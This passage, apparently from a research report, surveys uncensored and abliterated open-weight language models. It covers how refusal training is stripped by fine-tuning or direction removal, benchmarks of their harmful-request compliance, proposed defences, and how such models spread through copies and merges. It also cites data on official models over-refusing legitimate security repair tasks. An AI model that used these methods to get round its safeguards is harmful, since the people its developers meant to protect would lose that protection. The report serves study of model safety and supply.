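On another test, the same model refused 10 of 100 requests, and a copy edited further with Heretic refused 6, according to Featherless' listing for the copy, *Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition-heretic-2* (2025). If the Venice edition's refusal rate on this test were 2.2 percent, the chance of seeing 10 or more refusals would be only about 1 in 10,000. The tests must therefore have differed, perhaps in the requests, the system prompt or the definition of a refusal. Dolphin's card includes a system prompt for making the model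 as uncensored as possible, which could explain part of the gap.

By mid-2026, the latest Dolphin release was Venice Role Play Uncensored, built from the Venice edition. Dolphin gave it two rounds of continued pretraining, in which a model goes back to predicting the next word of a text, and then a little training on example replies. It is a real counterpart to Tavernkeeper, the role-play model in the invented family. Mistral made the pretrained base and the instruction-tuned assistant. Dolphin removed most of the assistant's refusals, then trained the result for role-play. The role-play model's card doesn't give a refusal rate.

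### Who adds the safeguards?

On the model card for Dolphin 2.9 70B, Hartford and colleagues warn that the model will comply even with unethical requests. They advise adding an "alignment layer" before offering the model as a service. They don't explain what this layer should be, but it could be a system prompt, a separate model that screens requests, or further training. The advice fits Hartford's argument that whoever deploys a model should choose its values.

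One objection is that people who build on the model may never see the advice to add safeguards. It appears on the 2.9 card but not on the cards for Dolphin 3.0, the Venice edition or X1 8B. Those cards tell users to set their own guidelines through the system prompt and say they are responsible for what they generate, which encourages them much less strongly to add safeguards.

The advice can also get lost when someone makes a new model from a Dolphin model. The card for AnmolRaj90's *uncensored dolphin 8b* lists the developer, the license, the parent (Dolphin 2.9.4) and the training software, and almost nothing else. A user would have to go to the parent's page to find any warning. Many application builders don't need to open a card because they get Dolphin through Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models with a single command.

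Hartford pointed out that a company running a public chatbot has its own reasons to add safeguards, including legal protection and its reputation. But the company can only act on those reasons if it knows that the model lacks safeguards. The word "uncensored" in a model's name is a good hint, but a model descended from it may have a completely different name.

### What each method passes on

An abliterated model is its official parent with a small, regular change. If E stands for the whole edit, then

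θ(abliterated) = θ(official) − E

The edit E changes dozens of matrices, but it is localised in the sense that removing a single direction changes only what each matrix outputs along that direction. Everything else the developer trained into the model stays the same.

A Dolphin made from a pretrained base is more like a sibling of the official assistant. Both are the same base plus a task vector:

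θ(Dolphin) = θ(base) + τ(Dolphin)

θ(official) = θ(base) + τ(official)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives τ(Dolphin) − τ(official). This difference includes all the ways the two kinds of training had different effects, such as on writing style, coding, conversation and refusals. No separate part of it represents the missing refusals, and this Dolphin has no earlier version that had safety training. When the parent is an instruction-tuned model, the parent is such a version, but the overwriting of its safety training is still mixed in with the other effects of the Dolphin training.

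How widely the changes spread depends on the training. Hartford and colleagues made the 70-billion-weight Dolphin 2.9 with an adapter, which limits the rank of the change to each matrix. For the Qwen2 72B model, they trained only selected parameters. Judging from how the methods work, these changes are probably still more complicated than removing one direction everywhere. Nobody seems to have measured how widely the changes that affect refusals spread in a Dolphin model.

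An uncensored fine-tune also passes on quirks unrelated to refusals. A bug in the Dolphin 2.9 dataset made the 70B model talk too much about its system message, and Hartford and colleagues suggested telling the model not to mention it. A model built from it could have inherited this habit along with the lack of refusals. Abliteration adds no training data, so it can't introduce this kind of quirk.

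The two methods probably also differ in how easily refusals could come back. In an abliterated model, much of what the developer taught about refusing may still be in the weights, and later training only has to let the model write along the refusal direction again. A Dolphin made from an instruction-tuned parent may also keep some of that training, as the leftover refusals in the Phi 3 model suggest. A Dolphin made from a pretrained base has less of that training to recover, so it should need more examples of refusing before it refuses reliably.

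## How fully do published uncensored models stop refusing, and what else changes?

On average, published uncensored models answer most harmful requests, but they vary widely. Some answer everything a tester sends, while others refuse as often as the official model they came from, despite their names. A later model built on one of them starts with its remaining refusals and any other changes the uncensoring made.

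### Twenty models from Hugging Face

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "abliterated", found 8,608 matching repositories by September 2025, and compared 20 modified models with five official ones. A script selected the 20 from many different families, favouring large and recent models in each. Eighteen of them have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, so the results apply to models whose makers were open about the modification.

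Each model received 50 requests. DeepSeek R1 wrote a first batch, which Sokhansanj edited by hand. Sokhansanj avoided the well-known public test sets because makers of uncensored models may have trained on them, which would make their models look more compliant than they are. Nearly all of the 50 were plain, with no tricks to get around a refusal.

GPT-5 labeled each reply as compliant if it gave all or part of what was requested, and as non-compliant if it did not or if it was garbled or empty. Sokhansanj also read 300 replies, and GPT-5's labels matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7 percent of them. Llama 3.3 70B, which Sokhansanj tried as an alternative judge, matched in only 68.3 percent, so a poor judge can badly distort the results of this kind of test.

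The modified models answered 80.0 percent of the requests on average, compared with 19.2 percent for the official ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Sokhansanj reported 74.1 percent and 18.8 percent. The standard deviation among the modified models was 11.4 points, so a compliance rate of 70 or 90 percent would not be unusual. Larger models were not consistently more or less compliant than smaller ones. About 3 percent of the modified models' replies were garbled or empty, while none of the official models' replies were.

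The gap between 80 and 19 percent only roughly measures the effect of uncensoring, because most of the 20 models were made from models other than the five official ones. One of the five, a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, already answered 39 percent of the requests, more than twice as many as any of the other four.

Some of the requests are harmful only by a particular government's standards. Sokhansanj wrote many of them around European and Chinese rules, and one is for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. An official model that writes the poem counts as complying with an "unsafe" request. The official models answered almost none of the requests for harmful instructions, such as a script for a phishing attack, while the modified models answered more than 75 percent. Compliance increased least on requests for biased content, perhaps because people who uncensor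 models care less about those.

A typical uncensored model in this test therefore failed to answer about one request in five. Heron-Abliterated, the invented model that answered 95 out of 100 requests, would have been one of the more thoroughly uncensored models.

### Twenty-three versions of one Google model

Sokhansanj's 20 models differ in their parents as well as in how people modified them. DreamFast, who publishes analyses of abliterated models on Hugging Face, avoided differences between parents in *Gemma 4 E4B* by comparing 23 modified versions of the same small open-weight model from Google. DreamFast chose versions that were popular or recent, gave each the same 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and had a language model judge the replies.

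A quarter of those requests are for copyrighted text, and Google's original model complied with all of these. This inflates every version's compliance rate, so the table also gives the rate for the other 300 requests.

| Version | Answered, all 400 requests | Answered, without copyright requests | Score on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's original | 30.8% | 7.7% | 87.0% |
| Highest compliance | 100.0% | 100.0% | 87.1% |
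| Fewest weight matrices changed | 93.8% | 91.7% | 87.9% |
| Most downloaded | 72.0% | 63.7% | 66.0% |
| Lowest compliance | 30.8% | 8.0% | 87.2% |

The most downloaded version, with almost 800,000 downloads against about 55,000 for the next, was also one of the most badly damaged. It lost 21 points on the mathematics test. Part of that loss came from formatting, but when any correctly computed final number counted, it still scored only 71.0 percent, compared with 88.0 percent for the original model. On the harmful requests, it returned 24 empty replies and another 39 that ran on until they hit the length limit, so some of its apparent refusals are probably malfunctions.

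DreamFast attributes the model's popularity to publicity, including a story that an AI agent had built it autonomously. Someone looking for a parent model could easily mistake the download count for a sign of quality and choose a model that is worse at arithmetic and less compliant than most of its rivals.

The maker of the least compliant version says it has an uncensored ancestor, but it answered 123 of 400 requests, the same number as Google's original. Its next-word probabilities on harmless prompts were also almost the same as the original's. The test can't show whether the model had an uncensored ancestor and the refusals came back, or whether it never had one in any meaningful sense. Either way, a user who trusted the description would be wrong about how the model behaves.

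Two of the 23 versions have identical weights, yet one answered 397 requests and the other 394, so differences of a few requests don't mean much. Random variation that small can't explain the difference between 72 and 100 percent.

An overall rate can also hide large differences between subjects. One version answered 86 percent of all the requests, but 98 percent of those about misinformation and only 57 percent of those about chemical and biological harms. A tester who asked mostly about misinformation would call it fully uncensored.

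### Are newer models harder to uncensor?

Part of this variation could come from the parent models, if developers have become better at training refusals that resist removal. Heretic's developer has made a similar argument, that removing refusal directions works well on older models but often fails on the latest ones, which need a newer method called arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA). ARA searches for weight changes that make the model process harmful prompts more like harmless ones, without looking for a refusal direction.

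Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared an older and a newer release in each of five pairs of models. Young edited both models in a pair with the same tool and the same nominal amount of searching, then sent them 972 harmful requests. An automatic judge decided which replies were refusals. Residual refusal is the share of requests that an edited model still refuses.

Each cell in the table gives the older model's refusal rate, then the newer model's. The middle column averages over the three or four direction-based methods Young tried.

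| Pair | Before editing | After removing directions | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8%, 89.9% | 31.3%, 42.1% | 6.1%, 40.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 88.3%, 89.3% | 61.4%, 66.1% | 26.6%, 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2%, 84.1% | 21.5%, 58.3% | 13.3%, 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | 55.7%, 73.6% | 14.5%, 13.2% | 4.9%, 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1%, 88.5% | 24.8%, 42.1% | 4.7%, 18.9% |

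Newer models are not consistently harder or easier to uncensor. Removing directions worked much less well on the newer OLMo model than on the older one, but ARA worked about equally well on both. ARA worked far better on the newer Gemma model than on its predecessor, but less well on the newer Qwen models than on theirs. Results also vary by chance from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 9 points when Young repeated the edits on the smallest pair, and each ARA figure in the table comes from a single run. Only the difference between the OLMo models after removing directions was clear under every assumption Young made about this variation.

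These rates also depend on how much effort goes into the edit. Young tested eight abliterated models published by other people, and four of them refused less often than Young's own best edit of the same parent. Of the two made from Qwen3.8-27B, one refused 1.4 percent of the requests and the other 26.4 percent. The second had the same parent, method and default settings as Young's own ARA edit, which refused 40.4 percent, so models that match on all three can still differ by 14 points.

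One of Young's edits left Gemma 4 31B refusing 90.1 percent of requests, slightly more than before. Young published this model along with most of the others, so at least one public abliterated model refuses as much as its parent.

The refusal counts that makers publish don't fully solve this problem. Heretic counts a reply as a refusal if its opening contains one of 33 marker phrases. Across Young's 42 edited models, counts of this kind matched the judge on average but were off by 7 points for the typical model, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A model whose page reports 6 refusals out of 100 might refuse almost none, or twice as many. Nobody has checked Young's judge against human readers on edited models, so it isn't a perfect standard either.

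The word "abliterated" or "uncensored" in a model's name describes what its maker was trying to do. Somebody has to test that particular model to find out whether it worked.

### Can developers make refusals harder to remove?

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) observed that most refusals look alike. A model that always begins with "I cannot provide" may concentrate its refusals in one direction, which would make them easy to remove. They trained three small models to give longer refusals, with a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then the ethical reasons for it. The training data contained 4,289 of these refusals, plus 5,711 ordinary conversations to keep the models generally useful.

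They then abliterated the models that had this extra training and the ones that didn't, and asked them 550 harmful questions. The last column shows scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Refusal rate after abliteration, ordinary version | Refusal rate after abliteration, extended refusals | MMLU before and after abliteration, extended refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 46.4, 41.8 |
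| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.0, 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 59.6, 54.4 |

This is a very large effect for such a simple change. The training lowered each model's MMLU score by about one point and made it slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. It also made refusals longer. They start with an overview, so someone who asks how to spoof an email address gets a short description of email spoofing before the model refuses.

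Abliteration did more damage to the models that had learned extended refusals. Two of them lost about 5 points on MMLU, and about 11 percent of the Llama model's replies were incoherent afterward. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this to mean that refusal had become more entangled with the rest of the model. A developer might welcome this, since it makes the abliterated version less useful.

The defence is less secure than the refusal rates suggest, though. Abu Shairah and colleagues removed only one direction at a time, and tools such as Heretic can do more than that. They also didn't test the defence against Dolphin-style training, and longer refusals wouldn't obviously protect against it. They tested only three models, the largest of which had 7 billion weights.

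Other defences have done poorly against attackers who make repeated attempts. Young describes a test on Llama 3.1 8B of defences designed mainly to resist harmful fine-tuning. The attacker tried up to 96 different abliterations and kept the best, which succeeded between 79 and 98 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent on the undefended model. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers led by the university and FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, tested 21 leading open-weight models and were able to tamper with all of them.

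In safety pretraining, the developer shapes the pretraining data, for example by filtering out or rewriting harmful text, instead of teaching a finished model to refuse. Young cites a study of a model with 1.7 billion weights in which the full safety-pretraining recipe resisted abliteration best. That is encouraging, but it is one small model, and the study's conclusions could change with the choice of judge. Pretraining is also the most expensive stage of making a model, so a developer can't cheaply add this protection to an existing model, and can't add it at all to copies that people have already downloaded.

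### More optimism and less doubt

Abliteration is meant to remove refusals and change nothing else. A careful edit often leaves scores on standard ability tests nearly unchanged, as the Gemma 4 comparison shows. But those tests don't measure a model's inclinations, such as how cautious it is when the evidence is unclear.

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, measured this with stock predictions. Four models played the research director of an investment fund. They read analysts' reports and the transcript of a debate about a company, then predicted whether its shares would go up or down. Each model made five predictions per company per week for 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 predictions.

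The four models were a Gemma 4 model, a Qwen3 model and an abliterated copy of each. The Hugging Face publisher huihui-ai made both copies. The two models in each pair read the same material. Weekly share prices are close to unpredictable, so a consistent difference within a pair should reflect the models' inclinations, not their skill. The task is unrelated to refusal, and the original models never refused it.

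The abliterated Gemma model predicted a rise more often than the original did, by 12.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0). The difference for Qwen was 7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7).

The rise in Polish shares over the period does not explain this difference, because both models in a pair were tested on the same market, and the abliterated ones were also more optimistic in the weeks when it fell. Worse instruction-following does not explain it either. The two Qwen models did equally well on Fafuła's checks for this, and the abliterated Gemma model was only slightly less specific in one part of its answers.

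Both abliterated models also wrote longer justifications and used fewer words expressing uncertainty, but their stated confidence moved in opposite directions. On a scale from 0 to 1, it rose by 0.109 for Qwen and fell by 0.008 for Gemma. Gemma's average changed little, but the share of its predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or less grew from 16 to 30 percent. Optimism is the best supported of these findings because Fafuła predicted it in advance. A prediction about very low confidence failed. The drop in uncertainty words is more tentative because Fafuła settled the word list only after the run.

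Side effects like this are unsurprising, because a refusal direction can also capture other differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. If one of those differences is general caution, removing the direction also removes some caution about share prices. Fafuła didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't easily account for the opposite changes in confidence.

DreamFast's results hint at the same thing. All 23 modified versions of the Google model scored lower than the original on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The version that answered every harmful request fell from 39.7 to 31.6 percent on one form of the test, although it did fine at mathematics. Correct answers on TruthfulQA tend to be the more cautious ones, so a less cautious model might well do worse. However, the 23 versions are far from independent, and several of the drops are small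 enough to be due to chance.

Hunter, a researcher at the counterterrorism centre NCITE, told NPR that some abliterated models have a bubbly manner and respond to a plan with "Oh, what a great idea to create this bomb." This more alarming example is anecdotal, but it would fit a possibility Fafuła raises, that the stock result reflects a general increase in positivity or agreeableness.

Fafuła tested a single task, in Polish, and took the abliterated models from a single source, Huihui-ai. Huihui-ai hasn't fully published its procedure, so something other than removing a direction could have contributed to the results. Fafuła found that the abliterated Gemma model came with an outdated chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. The template garbled the system prompt, so Fafuła had to discard the first run and repeat it with the correct template.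 Someone who builds on a published model may copy files like this along with the weights, and could then mistake a formatting bug for a change in the model.

### When fewer refusals help

Some people want an uncensored model because the official one refuses legitimate work. In computer security, for example, fixing a vulnerability requires much of the same vocabulary as exploiting it. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared official Gemma and Qwen models with abliterated versions on defensive tasks.

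The largest difference came when they asked Gemma to repair 59 vulnerabilities in Java programs. They worded each request in three ways: as ordinary code review, as a security review the user had permission to carry out, and in professional security language, for a total of 177 requests per model.

| Result | Official Gemma | Abliterated Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Usable repair, ordinary wording | 32 of 59 | 40 of 59 |
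| Usable repair, the two security wordings | 21 of 118 | 80 of 118 |
| Repaired program compiled, all wordings | 16 of 177 | 58 of 177 |
| Repair passed every test, all wordings | 2 of 177 | 6 of 177 |

Most of the abliterated model's advantage came from the requests with security wording. The official model did much worse when the request mentioned that the user had permission, which is the opposite of what a developer would want. Presumably it was reacting to words that also appear in attackers' requests.

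With ordinary wording, the official model produced more fully working repairs than the abliterated one, by 2 to 1 in Java, 6 to 5 in Python, and 7 to 4 in C and C++. These counts are too small to show that the official model was better, but they are no evidence that abliteration improves programming. The abliterated models were somewhat better at locating the vulnerable line of code. Qwen's first guess was right 4.1 percent of the time in the official version and 7.0 percent in the abliterated one, which is still too low to be very useful.

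Young cites another security test with a less favourable trade-off. Removing a single direction raised the model's task score from 0.46 to 0.50, but also raised its rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47. For defensive work, then, an abliterated model helps mainly where the official one would have refused because of the wording. A user could get some of the same benefit by describing the task in plainer language.

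### Do the side effects reach descendants?

Nobody appears to have tested how abliterated models behave after further training or merging. Fafuła and Li et al. each compared official models with their abliterated versions, but neither study included this test.

A fine-tune of an abliterated model may inherit some of that model's added optimism, because it starts from the same weights. There is no particular reason to expect training on fantasy dialogues to make a model more careful about share prices. But fine-tuning changes many weights and has side effects of its own, which could hide or cancel the earlier ones.

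DreamFast's comparison includes an abliterated version of the Google model that someone then trained for role-play. It scored 80.2 percent in mathematics, while versions that were only lightly abliterated scored about 88 percent. The role-play training, rather than the abliteration, probably caused most of that loss.

A proper test would need four models. In the invented family, these would be Heron, Heron-Abliterated and a copy of each after identical training on fantasy dialogues. If the two copies differed in optimism about as much as Heron and Heron-Abliterated do, the side effect would have survived the training, and if they didn't differ, the training would have erased it. With small models, the experiment would take fairly little compute, and it could also measure refusals.

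## How often do uncensored models become parents of later models?

Uncensored models have become parents of later models at least several hundred times, but nobody appears to have published a full count. Researchers have counted uncensored models, their repackaged copies and some of the merges made from them. They have mostly not counted fine-tunes like Tavernkeeper, whose maker started from a model with an uncensored ancestor but wasn't trying to uncensor anything.

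### What 10a Labs counted

The most detailed figures come from 10a Labs, whose researchers looked for uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. They searched for 43 terms closely tied to uncensoring and 12 that suggest it only in context, including Chinese and Japanese equivalents. They also checked everything published by 15 prolific makers, which could turn up models with uninformative names. Together, these searches produced 17,727 candidate repositories. A repository is the set of files behind one Hugging Face page, usually a single model.

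GPT-5 then put each candidate into one of five categories. It rejected 5,367 of them, about 30 percent, as false positives, and sorted the other 12,360 as follows:

| Category | Repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 | 28.1% |
| Repackaged copies | 8,164 | 66.1% |
| Merges | 547 | 4.4% |
| Datasets | 178 | 1.4% |

The datasets are training data, so they have no place in a family tree of weights.

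10a Labs did not check GPT-5's labels against human judgments, so the error rate is unknown. Errors matter most for the small categories. An error rate of 5 percent would mean almost 900 mislabeled candidate repositories, which is more than the total number of merges.

No category fits an ordinary fine-tune of an uncensored model, which is a bigger problem for questions about ancestry. 10a Labs defines an "original" as a model whose safety behaviour someone has intentionally modified. Tavernkeeper's maker only wanted better fantasy dialogue, so GPT-5 should have rejected Tavernkeeper as a false positive if the search found it.

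Some of the 3,471 originals are probably also children of other uncensored models. For example, Featherless lists a Heretic-edited copy of Dolphin's Venice edition. It is an original by 10a Labs' definition, although its parent was already uncensored. 10a Labs gives no figure for such originals.

### Copies and merges

The 8,164 copies of 3,471 originals average about 2.4 per original. This figure counts repackaged copies, which involve no new training, so it doesn't measure how often people build new models from an original. The hub shows quantized copies in a model's family tree alongside its fine-tunes and merges. For example, if ten people compressed Heron-Abliterated and one person merged it into Driftwood, the hub could record eleven children, but only Driftwood would be a new model and evidence that people build on Heron-Abliterated.

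The number of copies per original also varies widely around the average. The publisher huihui-ai made 192 of the originals, or under 6 percent, and other people made roughly 1,800 copies from them, or 22 percent of all copies. That is more than nine copies per original, compared with an average of about 1.9 for the rest. The Venice edition alone had 73, so many other models must have had one or none.

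The copying itself is even more concentrated. Three accounts produced 52 percent of the copies:

- mradermacher made 2,905. This account takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with people asking for conversions.
- Triangle104 made 936, choosing models with words like "uncensored" in their names or descriptions.
- RichardErkhov made 364, a small part of an output of more than 26,000 models of all kinds.

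The number of copies therefore depends heavily on what a few busy accounts choose to convert. It is a poor guide to how many people want to train or merge a model.

Merges are better evidence because a merge is a new model. 10a Labs found roughly one merge for every six originals, but the share of originals that became parents may differ, since dozens of merges may share one popular parent and a single merge may have several uncensored parents. *ultimate-llama-merged*, a page from the model-hosting company FriendliAI, describes a merge of three abliterated models, including Labonne's NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated and an abliterated copy of Dolphin 3.0.

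Many of the originals were also too new to have had much chance of becoming parents. Makers published about 89 a month in the 22 months before Heretic came out in November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Those rates imply that about 1,500 of the 3,471 originals, more than two-fifths, were under five months old when the collection ended. A model becomes a parent only after someone hears about it, chooses it and trains on top of it, so even a perfect count in March 2026 would have understated how many of these models eventually become parents.

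### Why copies outlive an account

After 10a Labs collected its data, Triangle104's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face. This removed one of the three largest sources of copies, but it didn't affect the originals, which other people had published, or anyone else's copies. People who had already downloaded the files could keep them.

Deleting an original has a similarly limited effect. Only 24 percent of the makers in the data also repackage models, so most copies are in accounts that the maker doesn't control. If the hobbyist behind Heron-Abliterated deletes it, the ten compressed copies will remain. An account called Iambackup has re-uploaded FailSpy's 2024 abliteration of Llama 3 under the same model name, so that model no longer depends on FailSpy's account.

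Copies on other websites are even harder to trace. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that 33 percent of the uncensored models its researchers identified on Hugging Face had also spread to five other platforms. 10a Labs makes the same point about Ollama, which keeps its own registry of models.

10a Labs concludes that removing makers' pages does little to reduce availability, and that the few large repackaging accounts are the bottleneck in supply. The first conclusion seems right. The second is less certain because 10a Labs didn't measure how many of Triangle104's 936 copies had equivalents elsewhere, or how quickly other accounts replaced the missing ones. Converting a model is automated, so another account could take over fairly easily.

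People can still train new models from a deleted model if someone has re-uploaded it. A full re-upload is as good a starting point as the original, although a heavily compressed copy is less convenient. Deletion does damage the record of ancestry. If Heron-Abliterated's page is gone, Driftwood's parent field points to a missing page, and visitors can no longer read what the hobbyist did to the weights.

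### Popularity in applications

10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Dolphin models accounted for 499 of them, or 30 percent. Models from huihui-ai accounted for only 109, despite their 1,800 copies.

10a Labs mostly attributes Dolphin's lead to how easy it is to get through Ollama. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43 percent of the applications, compared with 14 percent for direct downloads from Hugging Face. New applications also began appearing faster in mid-2025, months before Heretic increased the supply of uncensored models. This timing suggests that convenience matters more than supply, but doesn't prove it.

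An application isn't a descendant, since it runs the weights unchanged. Dolphin's 30 percent measures use, and people may use a model heavily without training on it. But applications can hide a model's identity, just as a new model's name can. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* describes Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service that offered users two Dolphin models as "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)."

### Four totals that don't match

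Other people have counted uncensored models and got different totals. Sokhansanj counted them and tested 20 for refusals in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. Another count comes from a public online catalogue of abliterated models, which its operators update every hour.

| Count | Data up to | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | July 1, 2025 | Language models judged to lack safeguards, including pretrained bases | 11,598 |
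| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 9, 2025 | Language models matching terms for uncensoring or role-play | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | Uncensored models, copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
| Public catalogue | Refreshed hourly | Abliterated models and their copies | Over 15,000 |

Dates explain part of the difference. The two 2025 counts came before Heretic, and the catalogue is still growing.

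Sokhansanj's search terms include "roleplay," "unlock" and "freed." A role-play model can still refuse harmful requests, so some of the 8,608 models may never have had their refusals removed. The models came from 1,303 accounts. At least 53.5 percent of the repositories contained files in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. Most GGUF files are repackaged copies, so the 8,608 also consists largely of copies.

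*Consiglieres in the Shadow* collected 17,104 language models, most of them by searching Hugging Face for 15 terms related to uncensoring and the names of 41 mainstream models. A few hundred came from other sources. The researchers then drew a graph of every model and training dataset, linking two wherever someone had made one from the other by training, merging, compressing or copying. They labeled 2,436 of the models by hand, half as having safeguards and half as lacking them, and trained a neural network to label the rest using each model's description and those of its neighbors in the graph.

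A model's neighbours are useful when its own page is uninformative. The page for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B has no information about safeguards, but it lists a training dataset full of harmful content. The researchers inferred from this that the model was uncensored, and in their test it answered about 93 percent of harmful requests.

The network classified 99 percent of the hand-labeled models correctly, compared with 74 percent for a plain keyword search. This strongly supports using family relations to find uncensored models. However, the researchers could only label models whose descriptions made their status clear, so the 99 percent comes from the easier cases. The method is probably less accurate for models with little or no description.

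Their definition is broader than this report's because it includes any model without adequate safeguards. The most downloaded model on their list, at almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an official pretrained base model that was not modified to remove safeguards. Some of Mistral's official instruction-tuned models also meet the definition.

They sorted the 11,598 models by how people had made them:

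- 8,647 by compression
- 1,620 by training
- 744 by merging
- 548 by abliteration

Some models fall into more than one group, and the researchers couldn't determine the method for about 2 percent. Copies make up three quarters of the models in this count and two thirds of those in 10a Labs' count. Merges make up 6.4 percent and 4.4 percent, respectively. These shares are close even though the two teams worked differently, so it seems safe to say that most models people call uncensored are copies of other uncensored models.

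The 744 merges are the closest thing to a published count of uncensored models becoming parents, because the researchers describe each as combining at least one uncensored model with others. For example, SwallowMaid-8B-L3-SPPO-abliterated combines six models in three stages, two of them uncensored. But the researchers' definition of "uncensored" is broad, so a merge could be counted just because one of its parents was an ordinary Mistral model.

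The graph also can't show whether a lack of refusals passes from parent to child. The network uses a model's relatives to predict its status, which partly assumes that it does, so a finding that descendants of uncensored models are usually uncensored would be partly circular.

The public catalogue is supposed to cover only abliterated models, yet it has the largest total. It lists every quantized version and also includes models made with custom fine-tuning. NPR's figure of over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026 was less than half that total, which suggests how much the totals depend on what each count includes.

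The catalogue also reports chains of models six generations deep, so some uncensored models have distant descendants. It isn't clear how many such chains there are, or how many of their steps are new training instead of another abliteration or a compressed copy. Laufer and colleagues found much longer chains, of nearly 40 generations, in their records of the whole Hugging Face site.

### The models a keyword search misses

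All of these counts depend to some extent on searching for words like "uncensored" and "abliterated." Such searches work well for finding models whose makers advertise the lack of refusals, but they often miss those models' descendants, because people who build a new model usually give it a new name.

How many generations of descendants a search can find depends on which fields it covers. A search for "abliterated" in model names alone would miss ultimate-llama-merged, but one that includes the parent field would find it, because the word appears there three times. The parent field only helps for one generation, since a fine-tune of ultimate-llama-merged with a new name might not contain the word anywhere.

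Some direct children are just as hard to find. A user called Daemontatox fine-tuned Dolphin's Venice edition, one of the best-known uncensored models, and published the result as Kraken. Kraken's card correctly names the Venice edition as its parent, but neither model has "uncensored" in its name, and the card's tags are general ones such as "instruction-tuning" and "fine-tune." A search for "uncensored" in names, tags and parent fields would therefore miss Kraken.

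People who repackage a model normally keep its name because users search for it, while people who train or merge a new model have good reason to choose a different name. A keyword search will therefore find most of the copies but miss many of the children, so 4.4 percent is probably too low a figure for merges. The size of the error is unknown because 10a Labs didn't measure what share of uncensored models its search found.

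### A count that would settle it

The alternative is to start from known uncensored models and follow the recorded parent links to their descendants, whatever their names. People already do this for official models. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language model adoption, uses the parent field to identify derivatives. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) ranks small models by how many fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies they have. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face's 2026 report counts 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family, with roughly 180 to 210 more every day. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent for uncensored models as a group.

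A first attempt to measure this could use ModelBiome, the dataset in which Laufer and colleagues released their records of 1.86 million models and 3.02 million links between parents and children. In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) used it to track a different trait, the ability to process images. Cebrian recorded whether the parent and child in each link had the trait, and kept fine-tunes, merges, adapters and quantized copies separate. Only 50 of 22,928 fine-tunes of text-only models could process images, compared with 1,005 of 1,526 fine-tunes of models that already could.

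A similar count for uncensored models would have four steps:

1. Make a list of known uncensored models, leaving out pretrained bases and treating all the copies of a model as one.
2. Follow the recorded links from each model to its children, their children and so on, including links that pass through a copy.
3. Sort the descendants into fine-tunes, merges, further abliterations and copies.
4. Do the same for official models of similar size, age and family.

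The last step is to compare the result with the figure for comparable official models. If 10 percent of uncensored models were parents, that would be hard to interpret without knowing whether the figure for official models was 2 percent or 40 percent.

The count should also report both the share of uncensored models that have at least one child that isn't a copy and the share of all new models that have an uncensored ancestor. These shares could be very different. Suppose only 35 of the 3,471 originals, about 1 percent, had children, but each of the 35 had 1,000 descendants. Uncensored models would almost never become parents, but 35,000 models would have an uncensored ancestor. Someone choosing a model to download should care more about the second share.

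Anyone doing this would have to clean up the links first. There are more links than models in ModelBiome, although Horwitz and colleagues found that under 30 percent of models have a parent listed. Many relations are therefore probably in the data more than once. The labels on the links can also mislead:

- Hugging Face has no separate label for abliteration. The page that huihui-ai, in *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated*, gives one of its edited models shows it among 587 "fine-tunes" of Meta's original.
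- A "merge" may have one parent. The model that thanhdaonguyen, in *abllama-3-instruct*, describes as a merge takes all 32 layers from FailSpy's abliterated Llama 3 and combines them with nothing, so it is really a copy.
- A re-upload may point to the wrong place. Someone republished Dolphin's Venice edition with a family tree that names Mistral's pretrained base and leaves out Dolphin's page. The descendants of this copy would look like ordinary Mistral models.

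Even after cleaning, the result would be a minimum, because many parents go unrecorded, as *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on recovering ancestry from weights, points out. The ModelBiome data are also from July 2025, before Heretic. Going by Ritch's figure for November 2026, Hugging Face now has about 1.4 million more models than the dataset contains, so a current answer would need newer data. The dataset published with *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* also lists parents and types of relation, but it has only about 1.1 million models.

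### What the count might find

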